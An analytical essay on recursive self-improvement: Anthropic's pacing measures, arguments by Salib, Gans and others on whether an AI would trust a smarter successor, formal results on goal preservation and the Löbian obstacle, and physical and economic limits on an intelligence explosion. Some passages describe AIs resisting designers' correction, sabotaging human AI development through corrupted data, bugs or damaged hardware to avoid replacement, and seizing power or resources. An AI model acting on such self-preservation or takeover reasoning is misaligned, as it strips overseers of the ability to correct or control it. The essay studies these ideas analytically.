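People can also slow the process from outside, as Anthropic has recently begun to do with today's systems. These systems are not superintelligent and don't decide for themselves whether to build a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable". On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

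First, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. The second measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends in the same essay.

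A fixed wait matters more when the generation time, the time one system takes to produce a better one, is short. A 14-day wait makes a 180-day generation about 8% longer, but it would make a one-day generation 15 times as long. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because staff and older models can continue the research during the wait. So the rule slows improvement only a little at present, and would slow it much more if models could build their successors by themselves. Amodei says they can't yet, but may be able to "in the near future".

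Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and the company decides when the safety work is good enough for training to start. The 14-day rule also exempts research on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which research counts as that and which counts as capabilities work. These are fair objections to treating the measures as a reliable way to slow development. But Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and false statements in such a filing carry legal risk.

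Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely, would still apply then. Similarly, a superintelligence that paused would give up any benefit from its next improvement, even if it had no rivals.

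## Would a system trust a smarter version of itself?

A superintelligence might refuse its next upgrade because the upgraded version could turn against it. The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* by applying the standard argument about AI risk to the machines themselves. In that argument, a highly capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and alignment is hard. Salib argues that if these are reasons for people to fear machines smarter than they are, they are also reasons for a machine to fear a smarter successor.

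In his simplest case, a system that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect the world's steel. The first system detects its mistake when the second starts taking apart the first one's hardware.

A system that gives its successor the same goal could create a direct competitor. Suppose the first system's reward counts only the paperclips it makes itself. If it copies this reward into the successor, the successor will be rewarded only for its own paperclips. The two will then compete for the same metal, and the successor will be better at getting it. A reward that counted everyone's paperclips would avoid the conflict, but Salib thinks developers would rarely use one, because rewarding a system for what others do teaches it very little.

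The two systems could instead share a single reward counter, or the first could become the second by retraining itself. They might still have different goals, because training rewards behaviour and doesn't write a goal directly into the system. A system may learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a place where chests always outnumbered keys, so collecting every key helped it open more chests. When the researchers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys it could, although half of them were useless.

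Something similar could happen to the paperclip maker. Suppose its training rewarded it for making paperclips, but it came to care about bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to care about casting. The successor does better by the original reward, but the first system considers the metal used for casting wasted.

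A system could avoid new training by making exact copies of itself. But if its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy will want to bend the metal itself. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, since training usually rewards a system for its own actions. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members don't want.

Finally, a system could keep its software and move to faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is relatively safe for the system, though people might notice if it had to build a chip factory. He also suggests that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities, because the outside world would seem so slow.

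The argument is much weaker for copies and hardware than for retraining. A system that wants there to be many paperclips, whoever makes them, has little reason to fear a copy of itself. A system could also find a way to do the same calculations in half the time. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions such changes, which leave behaviour essentially the same. So a system afraid to retrain itself could still become much faster, and it might use the extra time to work out how to retrain itself safely.

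### Which ability comes first?

According to Salib, whether a system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the system does | Danger to people, before Salib weighs how likely each order is |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
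| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. To see the risk, a system only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is both capable and aligned. A system looking for a safe improvement would probably find many unsafe ones first.

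As evidence, he also notes that in 2024 most people could follow the argument about AI risk, but few could improve on the best AI and nobody had solved alignment. The language model GPT-4 could explain the risk but was not very good at machine learning research.

If alignment turned out easier than self-improvement, the last three orders in the table would become likely, and two of them look dangerous. But Salib thinks this would be good news, because people can already improve AI and should then be able to align it soon.

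He predicted that progress would level off when AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". Progress has continued since then, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because people still decide whether to build the next model.

A bigger problem is that a system can identify a risk and still take it. Suppose a system can make a million paperclips as it is, while a successor would make a trillion if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. If the system maximizes the expected number of paperclips, it should build the successor even if the chance of keeping the goal is only 1 in 500,000, because the expected number would then be two million.

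The system would usually do better to work on alignment before improving itself. If a century of research raised the chance that its successor kept its goal from 50% to 99%, and the delay lost only a thousandth of the trillion paperclips, the research would nearly double the expected number of paperclips. So Salib's argument gives a patient system a good reason to delay self-improvement, but a weaker reason to refuse it forever. A system that expected people to switch it off next week might not wait at all.

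Salib himself expects superhuman systems to solve alignment and then continue improving. They may not have to pause again if aligning a successor gets easier relative to the system's ability, since one solution may be enough for many generations. If it gets harder, they could face a longer pause before each generation.

### Could a system read its own goals?

A system might find it easier to align its successor than people find it to align AI, because it could inspect itself. Salib replies that a system can easily copy the reward its developers wrote, but the goals it actually learned are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Zhang and colleagues find that current models show only "quasi-introspection", with incomplete access to their own workings. To modify itself completely, a system would have to work out an adequate description of the parts that matter,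 though not necessarily copy every number.

This is true of today's neural networks, and a superintelligence might be much better than any person at interpreting them. It might also rebuild itself in a form that was easier to read. But it would have to transfer its goals to the new form before it could read them, so the first conversion would carry some of the risk it was meant to remove.

### An economic model of the same fear

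The economist Gans (2017) had already argued in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI faces a control problem with any AI it creates. He models a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength, so it may want to become stronger so it can take resources from people.

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that it can gain power only through one that specialises in power. If the paperclip maker switches on a power specialist, the specialist will be stronger and will use all resources to gain more power. It will take the paperclip maker's metal, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore leaves the specialist switched off.

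In Gans's model, an AI will switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take its resources. But neither it nor the research AIs will switch on an AI that specializes in power, because that AI could take their resources. The model therefore predicts that AIs will keep improving their technology without gaining the power to take resources from people.

This requires an AI to be good at research without also being able to gain power, which seems unlikely at high levels of ability. For example, a research AI that found a security flaw in its maker's software could use the flaw to take control of its maker.

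Gans discusses two other objections. The first is that the paperclip maker could program the power specialist to hand over whatever it took. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished, and because switching itself off would be irreversible, it might keep gathering power just in case. The second is that a system might improve itself directly and keep its original goals, without switching on a separate AI. Gans concedes that his result would then fail and that the paperclip maker might take everything. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a VoxEU column for general readers, Gans concludes that the greater risk is a person who deliberately builds an AI to seek power.

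### Could AIs agree to hold back?

Competition could force AI systems to improve themselves even if none of them wanted to. Salib answers that AIs might be better than people at agreeing to stop, because they could show each other their code, and exact copies could infer each other's plans. There might also be very few AIs capable of self-improvement at first, and if there were only one, it wouldn't need an agreement.

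Salib suggests in a note that the situation may be a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best for each player as long as everyone else cooperates. Suppose holding back from improving itself is worth 10 to a system if all the others hold back, and nothing if any of them doesn't. Improving itself is worth 8 if all the others hold back and 4 otherwise. A system should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all the others will. If each of the others has an independent 95% chance of holding back, the system should hold back when there are up to seven others. With eight, the chance that all of them hold back falls to about 66%, and the system should improve itself. If improving alone were worth 12 instead of 8, a system would do better to improve itself no matter what the others did.

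The proposal to share code also conflicts with Salib's main argument. He says a system can't safely build a successor because nobody can read the goals of a trained neural network. He admits in another note that, for the same reason, a system may not be able to understand the relevant parts of a rival's code. If systems learned to read each other's goals well enough to trust an agreement, they could probably check a successor's goals too, and would need the agreement less.

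Another difficulty is that people could keep building smarter AIs even if the existing ones didn't want them to. Salib considers whether the AIs might stop people by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. The AIs would have an extra motive, since people usually stop running old models when better ones arrive.

That motive could also lead a system to improve itself. Suppose it expects people to replace it next year with a model that has a 5% chance of sharing its goals. If a successor it designed itself would have a 30% chance, building one now may be its best option, although 30% would be a terrible gamble if it could stay as it was. A superintelligence with full control over its own future wouldn't have this reason to build a successor.

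### When does a rational agent keep its goals?

Salib assumes that a system would reject a successor with different goals. Everitt and colleagues show that this depends on how the system evaluates the future. They compare three kinds of agent that can change themselves in any way at any time:

- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the goals it will have then. It can get a perfect score by changing its goal to one that everything satisfies.
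- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its current goals but predicts that it will keep making the same choices after a change. It doesn't care whether it changes itself, so it may damage itself by accident.
- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its current goals and correctly predicts how it would behave after a change.

Suppose a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives any move the maximum score. The hedonistic agent uses the bug, but the realistic agent doesn't, because its current goal is to win and its future self would stop trying to.

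Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version will also choose perfectly, as judged by the original goal, in all the situations it reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* contains an earlier version of this result, for an agent that changes itself only when the change brings a definite gain. The newer theorem also covers an agent that is indifferent between two changes and picks one arbitrarily.

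An agent that protects its goal when it changes itself will also protect that goal from its designers, so if they specified it wrongly, the agent will resist correction. It may even stop itself from exploring or learning what people value, if its initial goal favours this.

The theorem has little bearing on becoming smarter, because the agent already makes perfect choices. Later versions can be faster but can't choose better. A real system would improve itself because it makes mistakes, and it might make one in choosing its successor.

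### Small mistakes that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an imperfect agent. It gets between 0 and 1 units of value at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so its total discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ). Its choices may fall short of the best possible total by a small amount ε.

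A loss of δ units at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ when the agent looks ahead from the first step. This has to be at most ε, so the later loss can be as large as

δ = ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the most the agent can get is 100. At first it can lose only 0.01, but after about 920 steps it could have changed itself into an agent that loses all 100. If it discounts more heavily, with γ = 0.9, its maximum is 10 and it could lose everything after about 67 steps. The agent accepts becoming so much worse because it discounts losses that far ahead to almost nothing.

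Other kinds of error don't grow this way. Tětek and colleagues prove that self-modification doesn't increase the worst possible loss for an agent that chooses perfectly but is slightly wrong about the world, what people value, or how much to discount the future. For example, if its measure of value is off by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.99, it can lose up to 2 units out of 100, and this limit stays the same over time. The agent keeps its slightly wrong goal because any other goal would be worse when judged by that one.

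The exponential loss is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody can correct the agent and that it doesn't reason explicitly about its own fallibility. The loss grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, so it grows slowly in a patient agent. With γ = 0.999999, an initial loss of 0.01 could grow to only about 0.027 after a million steps. A superintelligence that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would therefore be much safer from this problem.

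### Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

A very careful system could require a mathematical proof before changing itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical example, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems have replaced such proofs with tests and statistical estimates.

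But the agent that scores best on a test may not produce the best successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code. They found a mismatch between how well an agent scores on a coding test and how good it is as a starting point for further improvements.

Proofs run into a different problem, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, tried to solve. It is called the Löbian obstacle, after the mathematician Martin Löb. Suppose a parent reasons from a set of axioms T, and wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms:

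1. The successor will act only after proving in T that the action is safe.
2. The parent reads the successor's code and confirms that it follows this rule.
3. The parent now knows that T contains a proof of safety for every action the successor takes.
4. To conclude that these actions really are safe, the parent has to assume that if T proves an action safe, it is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway. If the parent simply added this principle to T for every statement, T would become inconsistent and could prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe.

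A parent system could check each of its successor's actions in advance, but not if the successor is smart enough to think of actions the parent wouldn't. Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* describes the general task as reasoning reliably about future versions far more intelligent than the reasoner.

A stronger set of axioms can be used to prove that a weaker set is trustworthy, so the parent could build a successor with slightly weaker axioms, which could do the same in turn. If the parent starts with 100 levels of extra strength, this works for 100 generations. However, each successor can prove less than its parent, which conflicts with the goal of self-improvement.

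Researchers have found ways around the obstacle. In one, each generation trusts the next on condition that a particular number doesn't encode a contradiction in some stronger mathematical theory. The system can check this for any given number but can't prove it for all numbers, and this gap keeps it consistent. The drawback is that the system believes the stronger theory contains a contradiction, which is presumably false. Another method uses an unknown number k that falls by one with each generation. From outside the system, we can see that k could be as large as we like, which allows any number of generations, but it is unclear what k would mean to the system itself.

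These methods deal with definite proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a system that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes how the strongest solutions lead to contradictions, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, a system that has to press a button might put it off every day because it trusts the next day's version of itself to press it.

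More recent work examines when an agent would want to modify itself at all. *Seeking Collaborators* identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful changes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* analyzes an agent that misjudges its own future choices by at most ε, whatever change to itself it considers. No such change can then look more than ε better than staying the same. The error carries over without being multiplied, but it will be a permanent obstacle unless it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

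The Löbian obstacle would stop only a system that requires proof. People learn new ways of thinking even though they can't prove that their own reasoning is sound. A system could likewise accept a small risk with each upgrade, but the risks would add up. If each upgrade has an independent 1% chance of spoiling its goals, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving 100 upgrades. For a 90% chance of surviving a thousand upgrades, the risk per upgrade would have to be about 1 in 10,000. A system that wanted to keep its goals might therefore prefer a few large upgrades to many small ones, unless the small ones were much easier to check.

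### A scale on which the parent always wins

*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that, on one measure of intelligence, an idealised system always ranks above any successor it builds alone and fully understands. The measure uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the finite numbers, followed by ω + 1, and so on.

Alexander assigns ordinals to certain computer programs. A program that prints nothing has rank 0, and a program that prints only that program has rank 1. In general, a program qualifies if everything it prints is a qualifying program, and its rank is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of the programs it prints. A program that prints programs of rank 0, 1, 2 and so on without end has rank ω. A system's score is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of the programs it knows to qualify.

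Now suppose a parent builds a child, knows its complete code, and knows that everything the child knows is true. The proof goes as follows:

1. Imagine telling the child to spend eternity listing qualifying programs of the highest ranks it can find.
2. The parent knows the child's code, so it can write a program P that would print the same list. It doesn't have to run P.
3. The parent knows the child is truthful, so it knows that every program on the list qualifies. It follows that P qualifies too.
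4. P's rank is above everything on the list, and is equal to the child's score.
5. The parent knows that P qualifies, so the parent's score is higher than P's rank, and therefore higher than the child's score.

If the child builds a grandchild in the same way, the score falls again. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, even from an infinite starting point. From ω, for example, the next step down has to be a finite number, and if that number is a million, at most a million steps are left. So every chain of such creations must end. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, that no line of organisms can go on forever with only one parent in each generation. The theorem also covers a system that rewrites itself, if it knows beforehand the new version's code and that the new version is truthful.

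The proof is about very unusual systems, which never know anything false and know every logical consequence of what they know. The parent must also be certain that the child is truthful, so the theorem doesn't apply to a parent that is only 99.9% sure. The score measures only one kind of mathematical knowledge. Alexander accepts that a child with a lower score could be faster and better at solving practical problems, so successors could keep getting more capable in most ways that matter while their scores fell.

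The proof also doesn't apply if two systems each write half of a child's code and keep their halves secret, because neither knows the whole code. Both can still trust the child if they trust each other. Splitting the code doesn't help much if one ancestor built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, because the child's score would still be below the ancestor's.

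A child could also learn from the world after its creation. The parent knows the code it wrote, but not everything the child will later observe. Alexander's earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), anticipates the objection that the parent may know the code only at the moment of creation. It concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", not that one is impossible.

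## What limits would further improvement run into?

A system that wanted to become smarter and trusted its successors could still reach a ceiling on its capacity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists six things that could set one: the limits of intelligence itself, how much intelligence a given amount of matter and energy can support, the type of hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data, and flaws in the system that started the process.

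Improvement stops at the lowest limit a system cannot get past. Suppose that on some scale a perfect reasoner scores a million, the best possible silicon chips allow 10,000, and the best possible neural network on those chips reaches 500. A neural network will stop at 500 unless it is clever enough by then to invent a different kind of algorithm. If that invention takes a score of 400, the system can get past 500. A similar system that runs out of useful data at 300 will stop there, because it is not clever enough to invent the new algorithm.

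Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop far below perfect reasoning, and that two explosions could end at different levels. People who discuss these explosions often assume that one would end only at perfect reasoning, and they predict what the resulting system would do by treating it as perfectly rational or even omniscient.

### Perfect reasoning

Some tasks have a low, obvious ceiling on performance. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses the example of noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy. A player who follows it never loses, and nobody can play better. In a world consisting only of this game, faster computers would just make the same moves sooner.

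Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 possible positions, compared with 5,478 in noughts and crosses, so no existing computer can complete the search. Chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect player of Go, which has about 2 × 10^170 positions.

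The real world is much richer than chess, but Hutter argues that intelligence may have an upper bound there as well. He doubts that people are close to it, because people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and there is no good argument that the series ends with us. But he can't rule it out. If we are close, even a machine with enormous computing power would be somewhat smarter than us, not incomprehensibly so. Small differences near the upper bound could still matter a great deal, as they do in a race won by a hundredth of a second.

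Even a perfect reasoner wouldn't know everything or always achieve its goals. Ord points out that it could still lose an unbalanced game. In chess, even the best possible player loses to a competent beginner when it has only a king against a king and queen.

A superintelligence would also struggle to predict chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by ten doublings, or about 20 days. Once the superintelligence has the best possible model, becoming more intelligent would not improve its forecasts unless it also had better measurements.

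A superintelligence would also need experiments. If two theories agree with all the existing data, thinking harder won't show which is true. A smarter system could choose more informative experiments and learn more from each, but directly observing a drug's effects after five years would still take five years.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, adds limits from computer science. No program can solve certain problems, and most theorists believe that many others take impractically long to solve exactly when the cases are large. Yampolskiy concludes that better answers to such problems will come from more hardware, not more intelligence. This is too strong, because a cleverer method can find a much better route for a huge fleet of delivery vans than a crude one can on the same computer, even if nobody ever finds the exact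 shortest route.

### Matter, energy and distance

Physics limits how fast anything can compute. Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem in quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most about 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram computer. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, so he calculated that the computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second.

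A leading AI chip performs very roughly 10^16 simple operations a second. Lloyd's figure is about 5 × 10^34 times higher, or 115 doublings. At the rate Hutter gives for Moore's law, one doubling every year and a half, that would take more than 170 years. But a computer that fast would have to use all its mass as energy, as much as a 20-megaton nuclear explosion releases. Any limit engineers could reach is probably far lower.

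Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An AI chip that draws a kilowatt and does 10^16 operations a second uses about 35 million times that energy per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 35,000 times the minimum. Doubling its efficiency about fifteen times would close that gap. After that, a computer could do more only by using more energy, running at a lower temperature or erasing fewer bits.

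There is far more energy available than we use. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 20 trillion times humanity's total power consumption and enough to erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits a second at room temperature. If checking a chess position required erasing a thousand bits, a computer with that much power could check every position in about four seconds, provided it could store the results. Checking every Go position at the same rate would take about 5 × 10^118 years.

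Such a computer would also have to get rid of its heat. To radiate the Sun's whole output at room temperature, it would need a sphere around the Sun with a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a signal would take 29 minutes to cross it. Cooling the sphere to 30 degrees above absolute zero would allow ten times as many erasures, but the sphere would have to be a hundred times wider, and a signal would take two days to cross it.

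Distance is a problem for smaller machines too. Light takes nearly half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter, sometimes called a Jupiter brain. An ordinary processor runs more than a billion cycles in that time. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, the delay would seem to last five and a half days. The parts would have to work mostly on their own, which is fine for work that divides into independent pieces but doesn't help with a long argument in which each step depends on the last.

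To get more than one star's energy, a system would have to leave the solar system. Ord notes that our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but that expansion beyond our own star is slow, with the volume reached growing as the cube of time. A system that spreads outward at a constant speed reaches eight times as much space in two thousand years as in one thousand, so its resources would grow only about eightfold over the second thousand years.

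All these limits leave room for a system far smarter than people. Hutter says that turning just the Earth into the best possible computer would produce a vastly different world, even without any mathematical singularity.

### Chips and algorithms

Improvement may never get near the physical limits if a system can't move on from the kind of chip or algorithm it started with. Ord thinks the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may use its computing power far less well than the best possible algorithm would.

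The human brain is evidence that today's designs can be improved. Hutter cites estimates that it does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, about as many as a leading chip, but the brain runs on about 20 watts. People also learn to speak from at most a few hundred million words, while large language models train on trillions. The brain is itself a neural network, though of a different kind, so this doesn't show that a system has to give up neural networks to do better.

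Changing the hardware is slow. Ord suggests that a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips could take decades to design, while improvements to a model's initial training take months. A superintelligence might do either much faster, but it would still have to build and test new machinery.

Ord suggests that, even with unlimited computing power, performance may level off on tasks where a program can't check the answer. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can, such as mathematics and coding. For example, a program can confirm that a proof is correct, but nobody has written one that can reliably tell whether a novel is good.

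### Learning without outside information

Training data could also run out, or lack what a system needs. According to Ord, existing data contains little of what people know but can't easily put into words, and little about the context in which they act. For example, a surgeon may feel that tissue is about to tear without being able to explain how they can tell. A system could collect this kind of data with sensors and robots, but not just by thinking.

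The extreme case is a system that gets no information from outside. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked whether anybody had a model of self-improvement for such a system. He excluded programs that change at random and are selected by an external test, because the programs don't choose the test.

Yampolskiy describes a bound that Mahoney proved for such systems. It concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The idea is as follows:

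1. A program P₁ writes an improved program P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no input from outside.
2. Anyone who has P₁ and the number n can recreate Pₙ by running the chain and stopping at the nth program.
3. So the shortest description of Pₙ is at most as long as P₁ plus a short fixed instruction and the number n.
4. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits.

The program's complexity can grow by only about 20 bits in a million generations, less than it takes to store three typed letters, and by only about 30 bits in a billion.

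Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right for facts about the outside world, since a program that has never had any information about a mountain can't work out the mountain's height by rewriting itself. But the bound doesn't limit skill in the same way. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a program that plays perfectly by searching every line to the end, though running it would take an enormous amount of computing. A closed system could start with the rules of chess and the axioms of arithmetic and keep getting better at both, as long as it had faster methods to discover or more hardware to use. A system with a camera or an internet connection isn't closed, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

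Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that no program can deliberately improve itself. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, the rewriting is part of its solution, so it could already solve the problem before the rewrite. This argument works only if "can solve" means "could solve eventually". In that sense, a student who learns to solve an equation after a year's study could already solve it at the start of the year, but the student has obviously improved.

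### Getting stuck early

Self-improvement could also stall before it gets close to any of these limits. Yampolskiy imagines taking a program that speeds up other programs and running it on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%. After a few more passes it would stop improving, about a quarter faster than when it started, although a completely different program might be a thousand times faster.

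A self-improving system could get stuck if every small change made it worse and only a large redesign would make it better. It might also have trouble recognising an improvement, because a change that makes it better at chess could make it worse at poker. Individually harmless bugs could build up over generations until together they caused a failure or led the system to misjudge its successors.

Yampolskiy suggests that a system may become too complicated to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. If the intelligence needed for self-understanding grows faster than the system's intelligence, a system that at first understood itself completely could lose this ability as it improved. But developers already improve neural networks that nobody fully understands, by trying changes and testing the results. A system could do the same to itself, though with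 less assurance that its goals would survive.

A system far smarter than people must already have passed any point below human level where improvement could stall, but it could still stall at a higher level. Ord mentions that growing size and complexity might halt improvement before a system became optimal in any sense. Whether that happens could depend on an accident of the original design, such as how easily the system's parts can be replaced one at a time.

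### Do good ideas run out?

Improvement can also slow down without reaching a ceiling. Thorstad bases much of his case against the singularity hypothesis on this possibility. He argues that its defenders need very strong evidence, because they predict that growth will keep accelerating until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Sustained growth alone wouldn't be enough to support that prediction, since at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

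Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch but the remaining ones are shrewder and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

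Computer chips show the same pattern. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into it. Thorstad considers this unsustainable and reports that most forecasters think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade.

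But the chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times, while the research needed for each doubling grew only 18 times. If the researchers had been AI programs running on a fixed number of these chips, the workforce would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work. So an intelligence explosion isn't ruled out just because ideas get harder to find. It matters whether they get harder faster than the supply of research grows. However, chip research also needs factories, equipment and experiments, which don't multiply just because the researchers do.

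A system with no deadline could also keep improving despite steep diminishing returns. Ord points out that in the standard economic models, progress can slow down but never stops. If the first doubling of capacity takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, ten doublings take about a thousand years and twenty take about a million. Thorstad would be right that this is no explosion, but after twenty doublings the system would still be about a million times more capable than when it started.

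### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a large increase in research labour might achieve little without more computing power. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Two inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve.

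The elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power makes a big difference when one of them grows very fast. If the two matter equally at the start, and labour then increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, research effort increases about 30 times with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort would stay below double its starting level however much labour was added.

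Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's ratio of research computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. Their main model gives an estimate of 2.58, so labour could replace computing power quite easily.

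Their second model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments at nearly the scale of the largest current models, which become more expensive as the models grow. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, better software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became *easier* to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then cause an explosion too.

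We can't tell from these data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so it could badly distort the second result.

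A related worry is that some algorithms help much more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computing power. If past progress depended on such discoveries, future progress would slow when computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, so growth in scale between measurements doesn't inflate the figures much.

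A shortage of computing power would limit an intelligence explosion that relied only on software. The shortage wouldn't be permanent for a system that could also design and build chips, but its improvement might then be limited by how fast factories could make them.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI progress has recently sped up, despite the evidence that ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to past data and compared how well they predicted results not used to fit them. Three of four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. So new techniques can speed up progress even if AI isn't doing the research.

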